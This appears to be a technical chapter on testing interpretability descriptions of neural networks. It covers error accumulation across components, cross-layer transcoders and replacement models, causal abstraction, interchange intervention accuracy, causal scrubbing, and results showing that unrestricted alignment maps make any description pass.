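Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, find the same restriction for simplified causal models. If the measure of error depends on distances between values, errors add up without being amplified as long as every map is short, meaning it never enlarges a distance. Their counterexample is a map that takes two points one unit apart to two points two units apart, which doubles the error between a prediction of the first point and a prediction of the second.

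### Random clauses in the 2-SAT description

Palumbo and colleagues measured how errors spread through their description of the logic network by corrupting the output of its first step, a parser that had made no mistakes. They replaced each clause with a random clause 1 per cent of the time. With ten clauses per formula, this affects 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent, of formulas. For the second step, they used the version with decision trees.

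| | Parser | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence, original description | 0.0000374 | 0.182 | 0.0128 |
| Prefix equivalence, random clauses | 0.0955 | 0.212 | 0.0315 |
| Component equivalence, random clauses | 0.0942 | 0.182 | 0.00433 |
| Sum of the component rates up to this point | 0.094 | 0.276 | 0.281 |

The first prefix and component rates differ slightly only because Palumbo and colleagues drew the random clauses separately for each test. The component rates for the two later steps are the same as before because those tests start from the network's activations and bypass the corrupted clauses. An analyst with only the component rates would know that the parser was faulty but not how much error it caused in the later steps.

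The sum overestimates that harm. In the hidden layer, the mismatch rate rises by three percentage points, although more than 9% of formulas now contain a wrong clause. Some of those formulas were already mismatches. Judging from these rates, about half of the altered formulas still match the network on all 34 hidden values. This is plausible because a wrong clause often makes no difference. A clause with two different variables rules out 8 of the 32 assignments, and the other nine clauses may rule out the same ones. If a formula has no solution, all the truth values are false, and many such formulas still have no solution after one clause changes.

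The mismatch rate falls to 0.0315 at the output, about a ninth of the summed limit. By the same calculation, roughly one in five altered formulas leads to a wrong answer.

The OR in the last step accounts for much of this fall, because most errors in its inputs don't change its output. A single error changes the answer only when no input should be true and one is wrongly marked true, or when exactly one should be true and it is missed. If the last step had instead checked whether the number of true inputs was odd, any single error would have changed the answer. Whether an error affects the final answer therefore depends on the operations that follow it, which a list of component rates doesn't describe.

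Replacing more of the network can reduce the error. With the random clauses, replacing only the parser with the description changed the network's answer on up to 5.8 per cent of formulas, while replacing the hidden layer as well changed it on only 3.1 per cent. When the description replaces only the parser, γ has to turn its clauses into activations using standard vectors, which are imperfect. Replacing both steps avoids this conversion because the clauses pass to the second step as symbols.

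### Replacing many layers of a language model

A three-step description gives little idea of what happens over dozens of layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer language model by building a "replacement model", which replaces the MLPs with a more interpretable component called a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate the MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. At each layer, it takes the MLP's input and predicts the outputs of that MLP and all later ones, as Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains.

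Goodfire, an interpretability company, distinguishes two ways to insert a transcoder into the model. A full replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP's output. A local replacement model also adds back the reconstruction error (the real output minus the predicted one), so every MLP's output matches its output in the original run.

In the full version, an error in an early layer changes what all later layers receive, as in a prefix test. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the paper, reports that the largest transcoder matched the original model's top answer on 50 per cent of prompts. That is far better than guessing from a large vocabulary, but a mismatch rate of 0.5 is too high for predicting what the model will usually write next.

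Errors small enough to be acceptable in one layer can produce such a rate when they accumulate over many. If a description made an uncorrected mistake on 3.8 per cent of inputs at each of 18 layers, independently, it would agree with the model on about half of all inputs (0.962¹⁸ ≈ 0.50). The real transcoder's errors probably don't follow this pattern, because its features write to many layers at once.

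#### Error terms

The local version reproduces the original output exactly because it adds the transcoder's errors back in, so the match is no evidence that the transcoder is accurate. If a transcoder always predicted zero, the error terms would equal the MLPs' real outputs, and adding them back would still reproduce the original output on every prompt. Judging the transcoder requires measuring how much of the output comes from its features and how much from the error terms.

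Analysts can examine the effect of errors in an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output. The software library *circuit-tracer* includes each error term in the graph as a separate node, alongside the features and the input words, and computes the direct effect of every node on every feature and on the logits. If the features raise the score of the model's answer by 6 and the error nodes raise it by 4, then 40 per cent of the direct support for that answer is unexplained.

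The error nodes' share can also be higher than it looks, because an error node in an early layer may activate a feature in a later one, and that feature then counts as part of the explained 6. To find the full share, an analyst has to trace effects backwards through the graph as well as add up those that reach the output directly.

Adding the errors back also prevents them from accumulating. Each layer's features receive the activations of the original run, so the local model measures errors one step at a time, like component equivalence. According to Knowledge Atlas, the attribution graphs also fix the attention patterns at their original values. A local replacement model therefore describes the computation on one prompt, partly with numbers copied from that computation. If an analyst changes a feature, the error terms keep their old values, although the real network's MLPs might have responded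 to the change in ways the transcoder fails to predict.

#### Unfamiliar activations

In the full version, errors can compound. Each transcoder is trained on the original model's activations. Once transcoders replace the early MLPs, the later ones receive activations that contain the earlier errors and may be unlike anything in their training data. They can then make larger errors than they did on the original activations, which moves the next layers' inputs even further from the training data. The lookup table for even and odd numbers failed for this reason, since it was perfect on the numbers from 0 to 9 but useless on the numbers it actually received.

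The formula for real-valued components allows for this through the sensitivities. The errors δ_i are computed from the network's own activations, and L_j limits how much the outputs of the description's later steps can change when their inputs are altered. But a full replacement model also keeps the original attention layers, so the product should include their sensitivities. For a large model, the resulting limit is unlikely to be close to the actual error, so running the full replacement model and counting its mismatches is more informative.

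#### Shortcuts across layers

A cross-layer transcoder can avoid some accumulation of error by skipping steps. Suppose one MLP computes whether a and b are both true, and a later MLP combines the result with c. A feature in the earlier layer could check a, b and c together and write the final result directly into the later layer's output. The transcoder would then predict the output correctly without computing the intermediate step, so no error could arise there.

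*Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* reports this kind of rewriting in a toy model of Boolean functions with a known circuit. The transcoders replaced computations that took several successive steps with sums of one-step computations. They matched the toy model's behaviour but did not show its intermediate steps. The penalties commonly used to keep the number of active features low can encourage this rewriting, since one feature incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of them.

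In real language models, the study also compared cross-layer transcoders with ordinary ones, which imitate one layer each. The two sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour. This evidence is preliminary, and the disagreement doesn't show which kind of transcoder is wrong. Still, a full replacement model's lower mismatch rate at the output may come from leaving out the network's intermediate steps rather than describing them better.

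### Simplifying a simplification

Errors also build up when someone simplifies a model in steps and compares each version only with the one before. Rischel and Weichwald examine this for causal models, which specify how variables influence each other and what happens when someone sets a variable from outside.

In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. Each has settings from 1 to 100, all equally likely, and the temperature T is also a whole number from 1 to 100. In the original model M, the probability that T = n is proportional to

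- 1/n² if both air conditioners are at 100,
- 1/n³ if only the first is at 100, and
- 1/100ⁿ if the first is at any other setting.

The first simplification, M′, ignores the second air conditioner and averages over its settings. The second simplification, M″, ignores the first air conditioner as well. If someone sets both air conditioners to 100, the KL divergence from M to M′ is 0.22 and the divergence from M′ to M″ is 0.39, both fairly small. The divergence from M to M″ is 1.52, more than twice their sum of 0.61.

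The predictions themselves have drifted a long way. The formulas give these probabilities of a temperature above 1 when both air conditioners are at 100:

| Model | What the temperature depends on | Chance of a temperature above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| M | both air conditioners | 39% |
| M′ | the first only | 17% |
| M″ | neither | 1.2% |

Rischel and Weichwald print the last figure as 0.01 per cent, but their definitions give 1.2 per cent and also reproduce all three of their divergences.

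KL divergence misses the drift because it weights each outcome by its probability in the first of the two distributions. For any distributions p, q and r,

D_KL(p‖r) = D_KL(p‖q) + Σ_y p(y) ln(q(y)/r(y)).

The last term resembles D_KL(q‖r), but it is weighted by p instead of q. M″ assigns high temperatures almost no probability. This has little effect on the comparison of M′ with M″ because high temperatures are uncommon in M′, but they are more than twice as common in M. With M's weights, the second step contributes 1.30 instead of 0.39, so the total is 0.22 + 1.30 = 1.52.

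Rischel and Weichwald prove that the divergence of each simplification step can be arbitrarily small while the total divergence is arbitrarily large. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.01 in the original model, 0.0001 in the first simplification and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in the second. The two steps have divergences of 0.036 and 0.022, but the divergence from the original model to the second simplification is 2.25.

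#### A measure that adds up

They replace KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares both distributions with their average m = (p + q)/2:

d(p, q) = √(½D_KL(p‖m) + ½D_KL(q‖m)).

With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If we toss a fair coin to decide whether to draw an outcome from p or q, the expression under the root is the average information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the toss.

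The Jensen–Shannon distance satisfies the triangle inequality, and passing two distributions through the same process, even a random one, never increases the distance between them. Rischel and Weichwald use these two properties to prove that the error of two simplifications in a row is at most the sum of their separate errors. For the air conditioners, the separate errors are 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37, which is below the bound of 0.42.

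However, the Jensen–Shannon distance gives little weight to rare outcomes, even when the models disagree about them by many orders of magnitude. In the example with probabilities of 0.01 and 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the distance is only 0.07, so a person worried about rare failures might prefer the KL divergence, which is 2.25.

The measure also takes the worst case over the values that someone could set. This suits models that predict probabilities, but it is too strict for deterministic components. Two different deterministic outputs have no outcome in common, so their distance is 1. A ReLU that is wrong on a single input is therefore as far from a correct one as a component that is wrong on every input. For deterministic components, the mismatch rate is more informative, and it also satisfies the triangle inequality.

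An error measure that can be added up across successive simplifications is most useful when the original is unavailable, as it is for many scientific models, where the original is the world. An analyst of a neural network, however, can always run the network. If each of five successive simplifications agrees with the previous version on 98 per cent of inputs, adding the errors guarantees only that the last version agrees with the network on at least 90 per cent. Comparing the last version with the network directly gives the actual figure.

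#### Two right parts and a wrong whole

Zennaro and colleagues use the same distance and prove the same limit for their own measures of error over two successive simplifications of a model. The total error can be smaller than the first error alone, and it is zero if the second simplification restores a mechanism that the first one changed.

But they also prove that errors do not add up in this way along a chain of causes inside one model. The errors for the effect of X on Y and the effect of Y on Z can both be zero while the error for the effect of X on Z is not.

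The proof uses a model in which X affects Z directly as well as through Y. For example, X could be the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. Y copies X, and Z is 0 if X and Y are equal and 1 if they differ. A simplified model leaves out the direct link. In it, Y copies X, and Z is another fair coin toss.

To test the first link, an analyst sets X and finds that Y copies it in both models. To test the second, the analyst sets Y. In the original model, X is still a coin toss, so it equals Y half the time and Z is 0 half the time, just as in the simplified model. Both links therefore have zero error. But if the analyst sets X and leaves Y alone, the original model makes Y equal to X, and Z is always 0. The simplified model gives 0 only half the time, so the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two models' distributions of Z is 0.56.

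The limit iε₀ still holds in this example because it uses a different test, component equivalence, which compares the two sides on the same input, in a run where X and Y keep their natural relationship. The decomposition also passes on every value that a later step needs, including X. In contrast, the causal test of the second link sets Y independently of X and then averages over X. Transformers have many such direct links, since activations can bypass a layer and affect later ones. Two tests that set different layers' activations separately may therefore both succeed even if the description omits a connection between layers.

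Zennaro and colleagues prove a similar result for causes that act together. Suppose W₁ and W₂ both copy the same coin toss, and Y is 1 if they differ. Setting either one alone makes Y a coin toss, so a simplified model in which Y is always a coin toss has no error when only one cause is set. But setting both determines Y, and the simplified model still treats it as a coin toss.

Checking a causal model thoroughly therefore means testing combinations of variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten variables, there are 57,002 ways to choose one group to set and a separate group to observe. Zennaro and colleagues also consider a much smaller collection of tests, with at most one per variable, where each test sets only that variable's direct causes. In the example with X, Y and Z, this collection has two tests, and the wrong model passes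 both.

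## Testing a description by intervention

A value can be readable from a network's activations even if no later layer uses it. To test whether one does, an analyst can overwrite the activations and check whether the output changes as the description predicts. Such experiments are much easier on networks than on the systems that most causal models describe, because an analyst can set any activation to any value and rerun the remaining layers.

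### Networks and descriptions as causal models

In a causal model, each variable has a mechanism that computes it from others, and an intervention overrides that mechanism with a chosen value. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. A description of the network is a causal model with far fewer variables.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define when the second model is a faithful simplification of the first. The analyst assigns a group of the network's variables to each variable in the description, with a map from the group's values to the variable's values. Let τ apply all these maps at once, so that it turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the description. For an intervention i on the network, let ω(i) be the matching intervention on the description. The description H is an exact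 abstraction of the network N if

τ(N_i) = H_ω(i)

for every i that has a match, where the two sides are the states after the interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the description.

The map τ serves the same purpose as α, but for all components together. If the analyst intervenes only on the inputs, the equation amounts to prefix equivalence with no mismatches. Interventions on internal variables also require that changing an intermediate value have the effect the description implies.

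### An interchange intervention step by step

Most settings of a network's activations have no counterpart in the description, so Geiger and colleagues intervene with values that the network produces on some input. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, while setting some activations to the values they have on another input, the source.

Suppose the task is to compute "(x and y) or z", where each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true). The description first computes P = "x and y" and then returns "P or z". The network computes h = ReLU(x + y − 1), carries z forward unchanged, and returns true if h + z is above 0.5. The hypothesis is that h stores P.

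1. *Run the base input*, (1, 1, 0). P is true and h is 1, so the description and the network both return true.
2. *Run the source input*, (0, 0, 1). P is false and h is 0, but both return true again because z is 1.
3. *Swap P in the description.* With P from the source and z from the base, it computes "false or false" and predicts false.
4. *Swap h in the network.* With h = 0 from the source and z = 0 from the base, the sum is 0 and the network returns false.
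5. *Compare the outputs.* They match, so the intervention succeeds.

Each input gives true by itself, so the prediction of false is a strict test. The network can output false only if h carries the result of "x and y" without also carrying z. Ablation is less informative here because setting h to zero would show that the network uses h, but not what h stands for.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

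Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such experiments in which the two outputs match:

IIA = Pr_{b,s}[N_{h←h(s)}(b) = H_{P←P(s)}(b)],

where b is the base input, s is the source, and the subscripts show which value comes from the source. Eight inputs make 64 pairs of base and source, and the network above succeeds on all of them. In eight of these pairs the base and source are identical, so the swap changes nothing and the test only compares ordinary outputs.

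A second network has one hidden unit for "x or z" and another for "y or z", and returns true if both are true. This is logically equivalent to "(x and y) or z", so its outputs are right on every input, but neither unit computes "x and y". Both units are true on (1, 1, 0) and on (0, 0, 1), so if we run the network on the first input and replace either or both units' values with those from the second, it still returns true. The description predicts false, because "x and y" is false on the second input and z is false on the first.

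The table shows the description's score for each supposed location of P. The last column covers only the pairs for which the description predicts that the swap will change the base output.

| Supposed location of P | Matches in all 64 pairs | Matches in the 12 pairs with a predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| First network, h | 64 (100%) | 12 |
| Second network, "x or z" | 44 (69%) | 4 |
| Second network, both units | 40 (62.5%) | 9 |
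| Either network, a unit with no effect on the output | 52 (81%) | 0 |

A unit with no effect scores higher than both locations in the second network because most swaps should leave the output unchanged. For example, P makes no difference when z is 1 in the base. An accuracy of 81 per cent can therefore mean that the analyst has found nothing, so a score needs either a comparison with this baseline or a separate figure for the swaps predicted to change the output.

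A description can also fail almost completely even when its intermediate values are easy to read. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It computes y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and returns half their sum. They simplify this by dropping y₃ and merging y₁ and y₂ into one variable with two values, "x₁ is at least as large" and "x₂ is larger". The resulting description determines which number is larger, then returns it.

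They present this description as an exact abstraction, but it fails under an intervention on the comparison. On the base input (4, 5), y₁ and y₂ are 0 and 1. On the source input (10, 3), they are 7 and 0. When the source values replace the base values, the description predicts 4, because the first number now counts as the larger, but the network returns (7 + 0 + 9)/2 = 8. The network's last step uses the size of the difference as well as its sign. If the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally likely, the outputs match only when the base and the source have the same difference. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 6.7 per cent, although the description predicts every output correctly when there is no intervention.

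### Averages and worst cases

Interchange intervention accuracy is one of many ways to grade an inexact abstraction. Geiger and colleagues' general definition leaves three choices to the analyst: a function d that compares two states of the description, a probability distribution D over interventions, and a statistic S that turns the comparisons into a single number. The score is

S_{i∼D}[d(τ(N_i), H_ω(i))].

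The measure is interchange intervention accuracy when d is 1 for matching outputs and 0 otherwise, D covers interchange interventions, and S is the mean. An analyst could instead compare all the variables, use KL divergence, or give more weight to inputs where mistakes are dangerous.

One of Geiger and colleagues' examples simplifies addition by rounding every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25, the simplified model adds 10 and 20 to get 30, while the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The simplified answer is 10 below the rounded true sum whenever the last digits add up to at least 10. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5.

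Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern proposed a stricter measure in 2019. According to Geiger and colleagues, it takes the maximum distance and uses no distribution over interventions. The rounded sums would have an error of 10 by this measure. Finding the maximum, like finding the worst-case difference between outputs, requires trying every case or proving a bound.

Testing every combination of inputs is feasible only for very small models. Geiger and colleagues built a network that receives four shapes and decides whether the first two and the last two either both match or both differ. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. Swapping the result of one of the two comparisons involves 81² = 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs, and swapping both results from separate sources involves 81³ = 531,441 combinations. The network passed every test, as expected, since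 they had set its weights by hand to follow the description.

### Finding where a value is stored

In a trained network, the analyst also has to find the activations that correspond to P. Between 2020 and 2022 researchers mostly proposed locations themselves and tested them, for instance in networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that an analyst who tests the wrong locations can miss a structure that is present.

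Swapping individual neurons can also fail to transfer a variable, because a network may store it across several neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that computes "x and y" but stores the inputs at an angle of 20 degrees to its neurons' axes. The input (0, 1) becomes the activations (0.34, 0.94), and (1, 0) becomes (0.94, −0.34). Suppose an analyst takes (0, 1) as the base and tries to transfer x from the source (1, 0) by swapping the first neuron. The activations become (0.94, 0.94), which represent x = 0.56 and y = 1.20, and the network returns false. Swapping along the tilted direction for x instead gives x = 1 and y = 1, and the network returns true, as the description predicts.

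Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns such directions from examples. It looks for a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, and replaces the base activations h(b) with

h(b) + RRᵀ(h(s) − h(b)).

The swap takes the source's values along those k directions and keeps the base's values along all others. Training adjusts R so that the network's outputs after the swap match the description's predictions as closely as possible. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) reports that the field has since converged on representations spread over many neurons.

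The search optimises the same quantity that the test measures, so a fair score requires input pairs that the search has not used. Even on those pairs, a sufficiently flexible map could make a false description pass the test, much as an unrestricted α can.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a test that replaces P's activations with those from a random input that has the same value of P, then checks whether the network still performs well. The replacement leaves every value in the description unchanged, so if the description is right, the two sets of activations should be interchangeable.

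It makes two kinds of replacement:

- Activations that represent a variable in the description come from a random input on which that variable has the same value.
- Activations that the description treats as irrelevant come from any random input.

The algorithm works backwards from the output, making as many of these replacements in a single run as the description allows. If one component feeds several others, each path from the input to the output can receive its own replacement. The network's activations may then come from dozens of inputs at once, but its performance should not suffer if the description is correct.

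Suppose an analyst claims that the second network's "x or z" unit stores P and its "y or z" unit stores z. Scrubbing replaces the first unit's activation with one from an input that has the same P, and the second unit's with one from an input that has the same z. Accuracy falls from 100 per cent to 69 per cent. Guessing with the right proportion of trues and falses would score 53 per cent, so the scrubbed network keeps only about a third of the original's advantage over guessing.

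Redwood Research scored real networks in a similar way but measured loss. Performance was 100 per cent if scrubbing left the loss unchanged, and 0 per cent if the loss was as high as with randomly shuffled labels. One of the networks was a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The description had three claims:

1. Two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no closing parenthesis lacks a partner.
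2. The first two heads get their information from the sequence's first position, where an earlier head has recorded the proportion of opening parentheses.
3. The third head uses the nesting depth at every position.

Claims 1 and 2 together recovered 88 per cent of performance, claims 1 and 3 recovered 84 per cent, and all three recovered 72 per cent. The fall was predictable because more specific claims allow more replacements. With all three claims, a single run could combine activations from 51 inputs. A vaguer description can therefore score higher without being more accurate. In the extreme case, where every variable in a description retains the whole input, activations can be replaced only with those from identical inputs, so the description scores 100 per cent.

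The other test concerned induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. The usual account is that an attention head finds the earlier A and copies what followed it. This account recovered only 35 per cent of performance in a two-layer model. Redwood Research raised the figure to 86 per cent by revising the account to let the head compare three consecutive tokens and to include more paths through the first layer.

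A high score doesn't guarantee that a description is faithful. Scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, because it would make the same replacements for either. Random replacements can also remove interference that normally harms the network, which makes an incomplete description look better. Because the score is an average, gains on some inputs can hide losses on others. In *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues tested scrubbing on artificial examples with known answers. It identified the true hypotheses and could measure how wrong others were, but they also found limitations.

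One member of the Redwood Research team later wrote that the low scores had led the team to abandon interpretability, and that he doubted anyone could produce very faithful explanations of anything but toy models. Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had worked reasonably well on small networks, and that descriptions of modular addition had held up in his own tests.

### Comparison with the four conditions

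The four conditions and the two intervention tests change different things inside the network.

| Test | Change inside the network | What the analyst compares | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence conditions | None | Intermediate values in the network and description | α |
| Replaceability conditions | The description's value for the same input replaces the network's | The network's output before and after | γ, and α for single components |
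| Interchange interventions | Values from a source input replace the base's | Outputs of the network and description after matching swaps | The location of each variable |
| Causal scrubbing | Values from inputs that the description treats as equivalent replace the originals | Average performance before and after | The location of each variable |

Interchange interventions can create combinations of values that never occur in an ordinary run, so they can reveal problems that the mismatch rates miss. For example, a description of the network for the larger of two numbers could keep both numbers as well as the comparison. An α can recover all three values from y₁, y₂ and y₃, and a γ can calculate the activations from them by subtraction and addition. All four mismatch rates are then zero, because the comparison always agrees with the two numbers in these tests. The swap from (10, 3) into (4,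 5) makes them disagree and shows that the network doesn't use the comparison by itself.

Interchange interventions can also show that a description omits a backup. In the earlier example with redundant copies, A and B both record whether x is at least 5, and the network returns "high" if either value is large. Suppose the description includes A but treats B as a constant −10. Each unit passes the four conditions when tested separately, since fixing B doesn't change the output while A is intact. But if the analyst transfers A from a low source into a high base, the description predicts "low" while B keeps the network's answer at "high". With inputs from 0 to 9, this happens for a quarter of the base–source pairs, so the description's accuracy is 75 per cent.

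The equivalence conditions catch other errors that interchange interventions miss. In the earlier network that represents 7 by −0.2, the description wrongly implies that the hidden value for "at least 5" is always positive. Every swap still succeeds, because swapping the hidden value makes both the network and the description return the answer for the source input. An interchange test specifies only where the value is, so it can't detect the error in α.

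The test can also miss false steps in a description if those steps don't affect the output. Suppose a network always returns "low", and a description says it checks whether x is at least 5, ignores the result and returns "low". The description scores 100 per cent even if the network never makes that check. It would fail the equivalence conditions if α couldn't recover the result of the check from the activations. Causal scrubbing has the same limitation because it also compares only outputs.

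Geiger and colleagues regard abstract interpretation as a special case of causal abstraction, with τ as the abstraction map and its inverse as the concretisation map. However, inverting α is usually not enough to obtain γ, because α usually sends many activations to the same symbol. The analyst must then choose one of those activations for the network to process, and the choice can matter a great deal. In the 2-SAT network, for example, lowering the activation that stood for "true" greatly increased the mismatch rates.

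An interchange intervention copies an activation from a real run, so the value has a realistic size and the analyst does not have to set γ by hand. However, it cannot test symbols that no available source input produces.

### Different procedures for different inputs

If 70 per cent of interchange interventions succeed, the description might be right about most inputs or misleading about all of them. Pîslar and colleagues propose dividing the inputs among several descriptions, which can then account for a network that is at different stages of a computation, or uses different procedures, on different inputs.

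GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to add three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10, learned to do so perfectly. Each description tested has one intermediate variable P, which is one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. If P is X + Y, for example, replacing P in 4 + 2 + 8 with its value from 3 + 5 + 7 should change the answer from 14 to 16.

Distributed alignment search with 256 directions found the three numbers separately in the first four layers, and only the complete sum by layer 11. In the layers between, the descriptions with partial sums were only partly accurate. The best partial sum was X + Y, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can use X, but not Z, when it processes Y.

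The description with the complete sum scored 100 per cent in every layer, but it does not show how the network reaches the answer. Pîslar and colleagues therefore treat it as a fallback and define a combined description's strength as the share of inputs assigned to any other description. They measure the combined description's faithfulness by interchange intervention accuracy.

To divide the inputs, the algorithm first tests every description on every pair of inputs, with each member serving once as the base and once as the source. For each description, it then ranks the inputs by how many swaps succeed and adds them to a group as long as the group's average accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. The largest group is assigned to its description, and the process repeats with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left over go to the fallback.

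In layer 7 of the addition network, combined descriptions covered more inputs than single ones when the required accuracy was between 90 and 100 per cent, but not when it was 80 per cent.

A second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. One family of descriptions evaluates the brackets first and works outwards. The other first applies De Morgan's laws, which turn this expression into "(not X) or Y". In layer 10, no single description covered more than half of the inputs with perfect accuracy. Combining a description in which P is X with one in which P is X after any negation covered 75 per cent. Another combination, which included an intermediate value from the De Morgan procedure, covered 88 per cent.

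These figures are less impressive when compared with an alignment that has no effect. If P is X, swaps among the 32 inputs on which X is true should never change the output, so such an alignment would pass every test on half of the inputs. The second description's P is true for 16 of the other 32, which raises the baseline to 75 per cent. The 88 per cent figure exceeds this baseline if each description is given only one group. The logic task also has only 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of inputs, and the search used 4,096 training examples, so the test probably included many training pairs.

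The addition task is harder to pass by accident, because only a tenth of its inputs share any particular value of X and at most a tenth share any particular sum of two numbers. Higher coverage on this task would be better evidence that the network uses different intermediate values on different inputs.

The groups are also just lists of inputs, so the combined description doesn't predict which procedure the network will use on an input outside the lists unless an analyst finds what the inputs in each group have in common. The algorithm scores swaps only within each group, so its accuracy figures don't cover interventions that combine a base from one group with a source from another.

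## Limits on the translation between activations and concepts

Distributed alignment search learns where a network stores each variable, and the four conditions require maps α and γ for every component. If the analyst doesn't limit how complicated these maps can be, almost any description with the right outputs will pass.

### When α does the work

Suppose a network receives a whole number from 1 to 10 and reports whether it is prime. Its first component only copies the number, and its second does all the testing. In a false description of this network, the first step decides whether the number is prime and the second reports the decision. Let α test whether the copied number is prime, and let γ map "prime" to 7 and "not prime" to 8.

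This description has a mismatch rate of zero under all four conditions. On the input 9, the network holds a 9 after its first component. The map α turns this into "not prime", which matches the output of the description's first step. In the other direction, γ turns "not prime" into 8, and the network's second component correctly outputs "no". Interchange interventions don't reveal the error either. If the analyst claims that the copied number stores the decision, and replaces a 7 with an 8 from another input, the outputs of the network and the description both change from "yes" to "no".

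The same trick works for a wide range of networks and descriptions:

1. *The activations identify the input.* If no two inputs give the same activations, some function recovers the input from them.
2. *α may be any function.* It can therefore recover the input and run the description's own steps on it. The result always equals the description's value, so both equivalence conditions hold.
3. *The description has the right outputs, and each output is within reach.* At every stage, some activations lead the rest of the network to each possible output.
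4. *γ may be any function.* It can run the rest of the description to find the final answer, and then supply activations that lead the network to that answer. Both replaceability conditions hold.

With unlimited maps, the four conditions test nothing beyond the outputs.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for interchange interventions. This case is harder because swaps create combinations of values that never occur in an ordinary run. Distributed alignment search rotates the activations before swapping, but Sutter and colleagues allow any invertible function φ in each layer. The analyst applies φ to the activations, swaps some of the resulting coordinates with those from another input, and applies the inverse of φ to get activations that the network can process.

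Their theorem states that every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could list them one after another. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare per layer.
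- The network solves the task.

The proof builds φ in two parts. The first covers the activations that reach a layer before anyone intervenes there. For these, φ gives every coordinate a different value for each set of activations. This is possible because these activations are countable, while a coordinate can take any real value. Each coordinate alone then identifies everything the algorithm has computed so far.

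The second part of the proof covers the new combinations that swaps create. The inverse of φ is not yet defined on these combinations, so it can be defined to map each one to activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. In effect, this builds the answer for every possible intervention into the inverse. There are always enough suitable activations to keep φ invertible.

Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. The theorem proves that a suitable φ exists, but not that a search could find it from a limited number of examples.

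#### Which premise to reject

Activations do not always identify the input, because ReLU discards information. The earlier network, with one unit for "x or z" and another for "y or z", loses too much for the theorem to apply. The inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) each turn both units on, although "x and y" is true only of the first. With (0, 0, 0) as the base, the description predicts true if the source is (1, 1, 0) and false if it is (0, 0, 1). The network receives the same values from both sources, so no φ can make both predictions correct.

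That objection is weak for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random initial weights keep all inputs distinct with probability 1. They also found no collisions in the small MLPs they tested. The assumption about outputs can also fail, since some language models have words that no activations can make the top answer, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

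The weakest premise is that the maps may be any functions. A critic can say that activations represent a value only if a sufficiently simple function can read it from them. On this view, the copied number in the first example doesn't represent the property "prime", because extracting it takes a calculation. But checking whether the number is above 5 also takes a calculation, though a much shorter one, so the critic has to say how much calculation still counts as reading.

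### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a search can find such maps in practice. For φ they used a reversible network, a neural network with an exact inverse, and varied its power by changing its size. One task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The description has a single internal variable that records whether the second half of the sentence names the two people in the original order or in reverse.

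They applied this description to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. With a non-linear φ, however, the description reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised, untrained models of every size.

An untrained network doesn't solve the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem. The problem is also easy to detect, because without a swap φ and its inverse cancel, and the network gives its own answers, which are useless for the task. Prefix equivalence at the last component compares these ordinary outputs, so it would reject the description. Interchange intervention accuracy can miss the problem when almost every test involves a swap, because φ can then correct the answer each time.

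Comparing outputs doesn't help when a trained network answers correctly, and the results then depend heavily on how powerful the translation φ is. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer φ scored almost perfectly throughout training, including at the start. Versions with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

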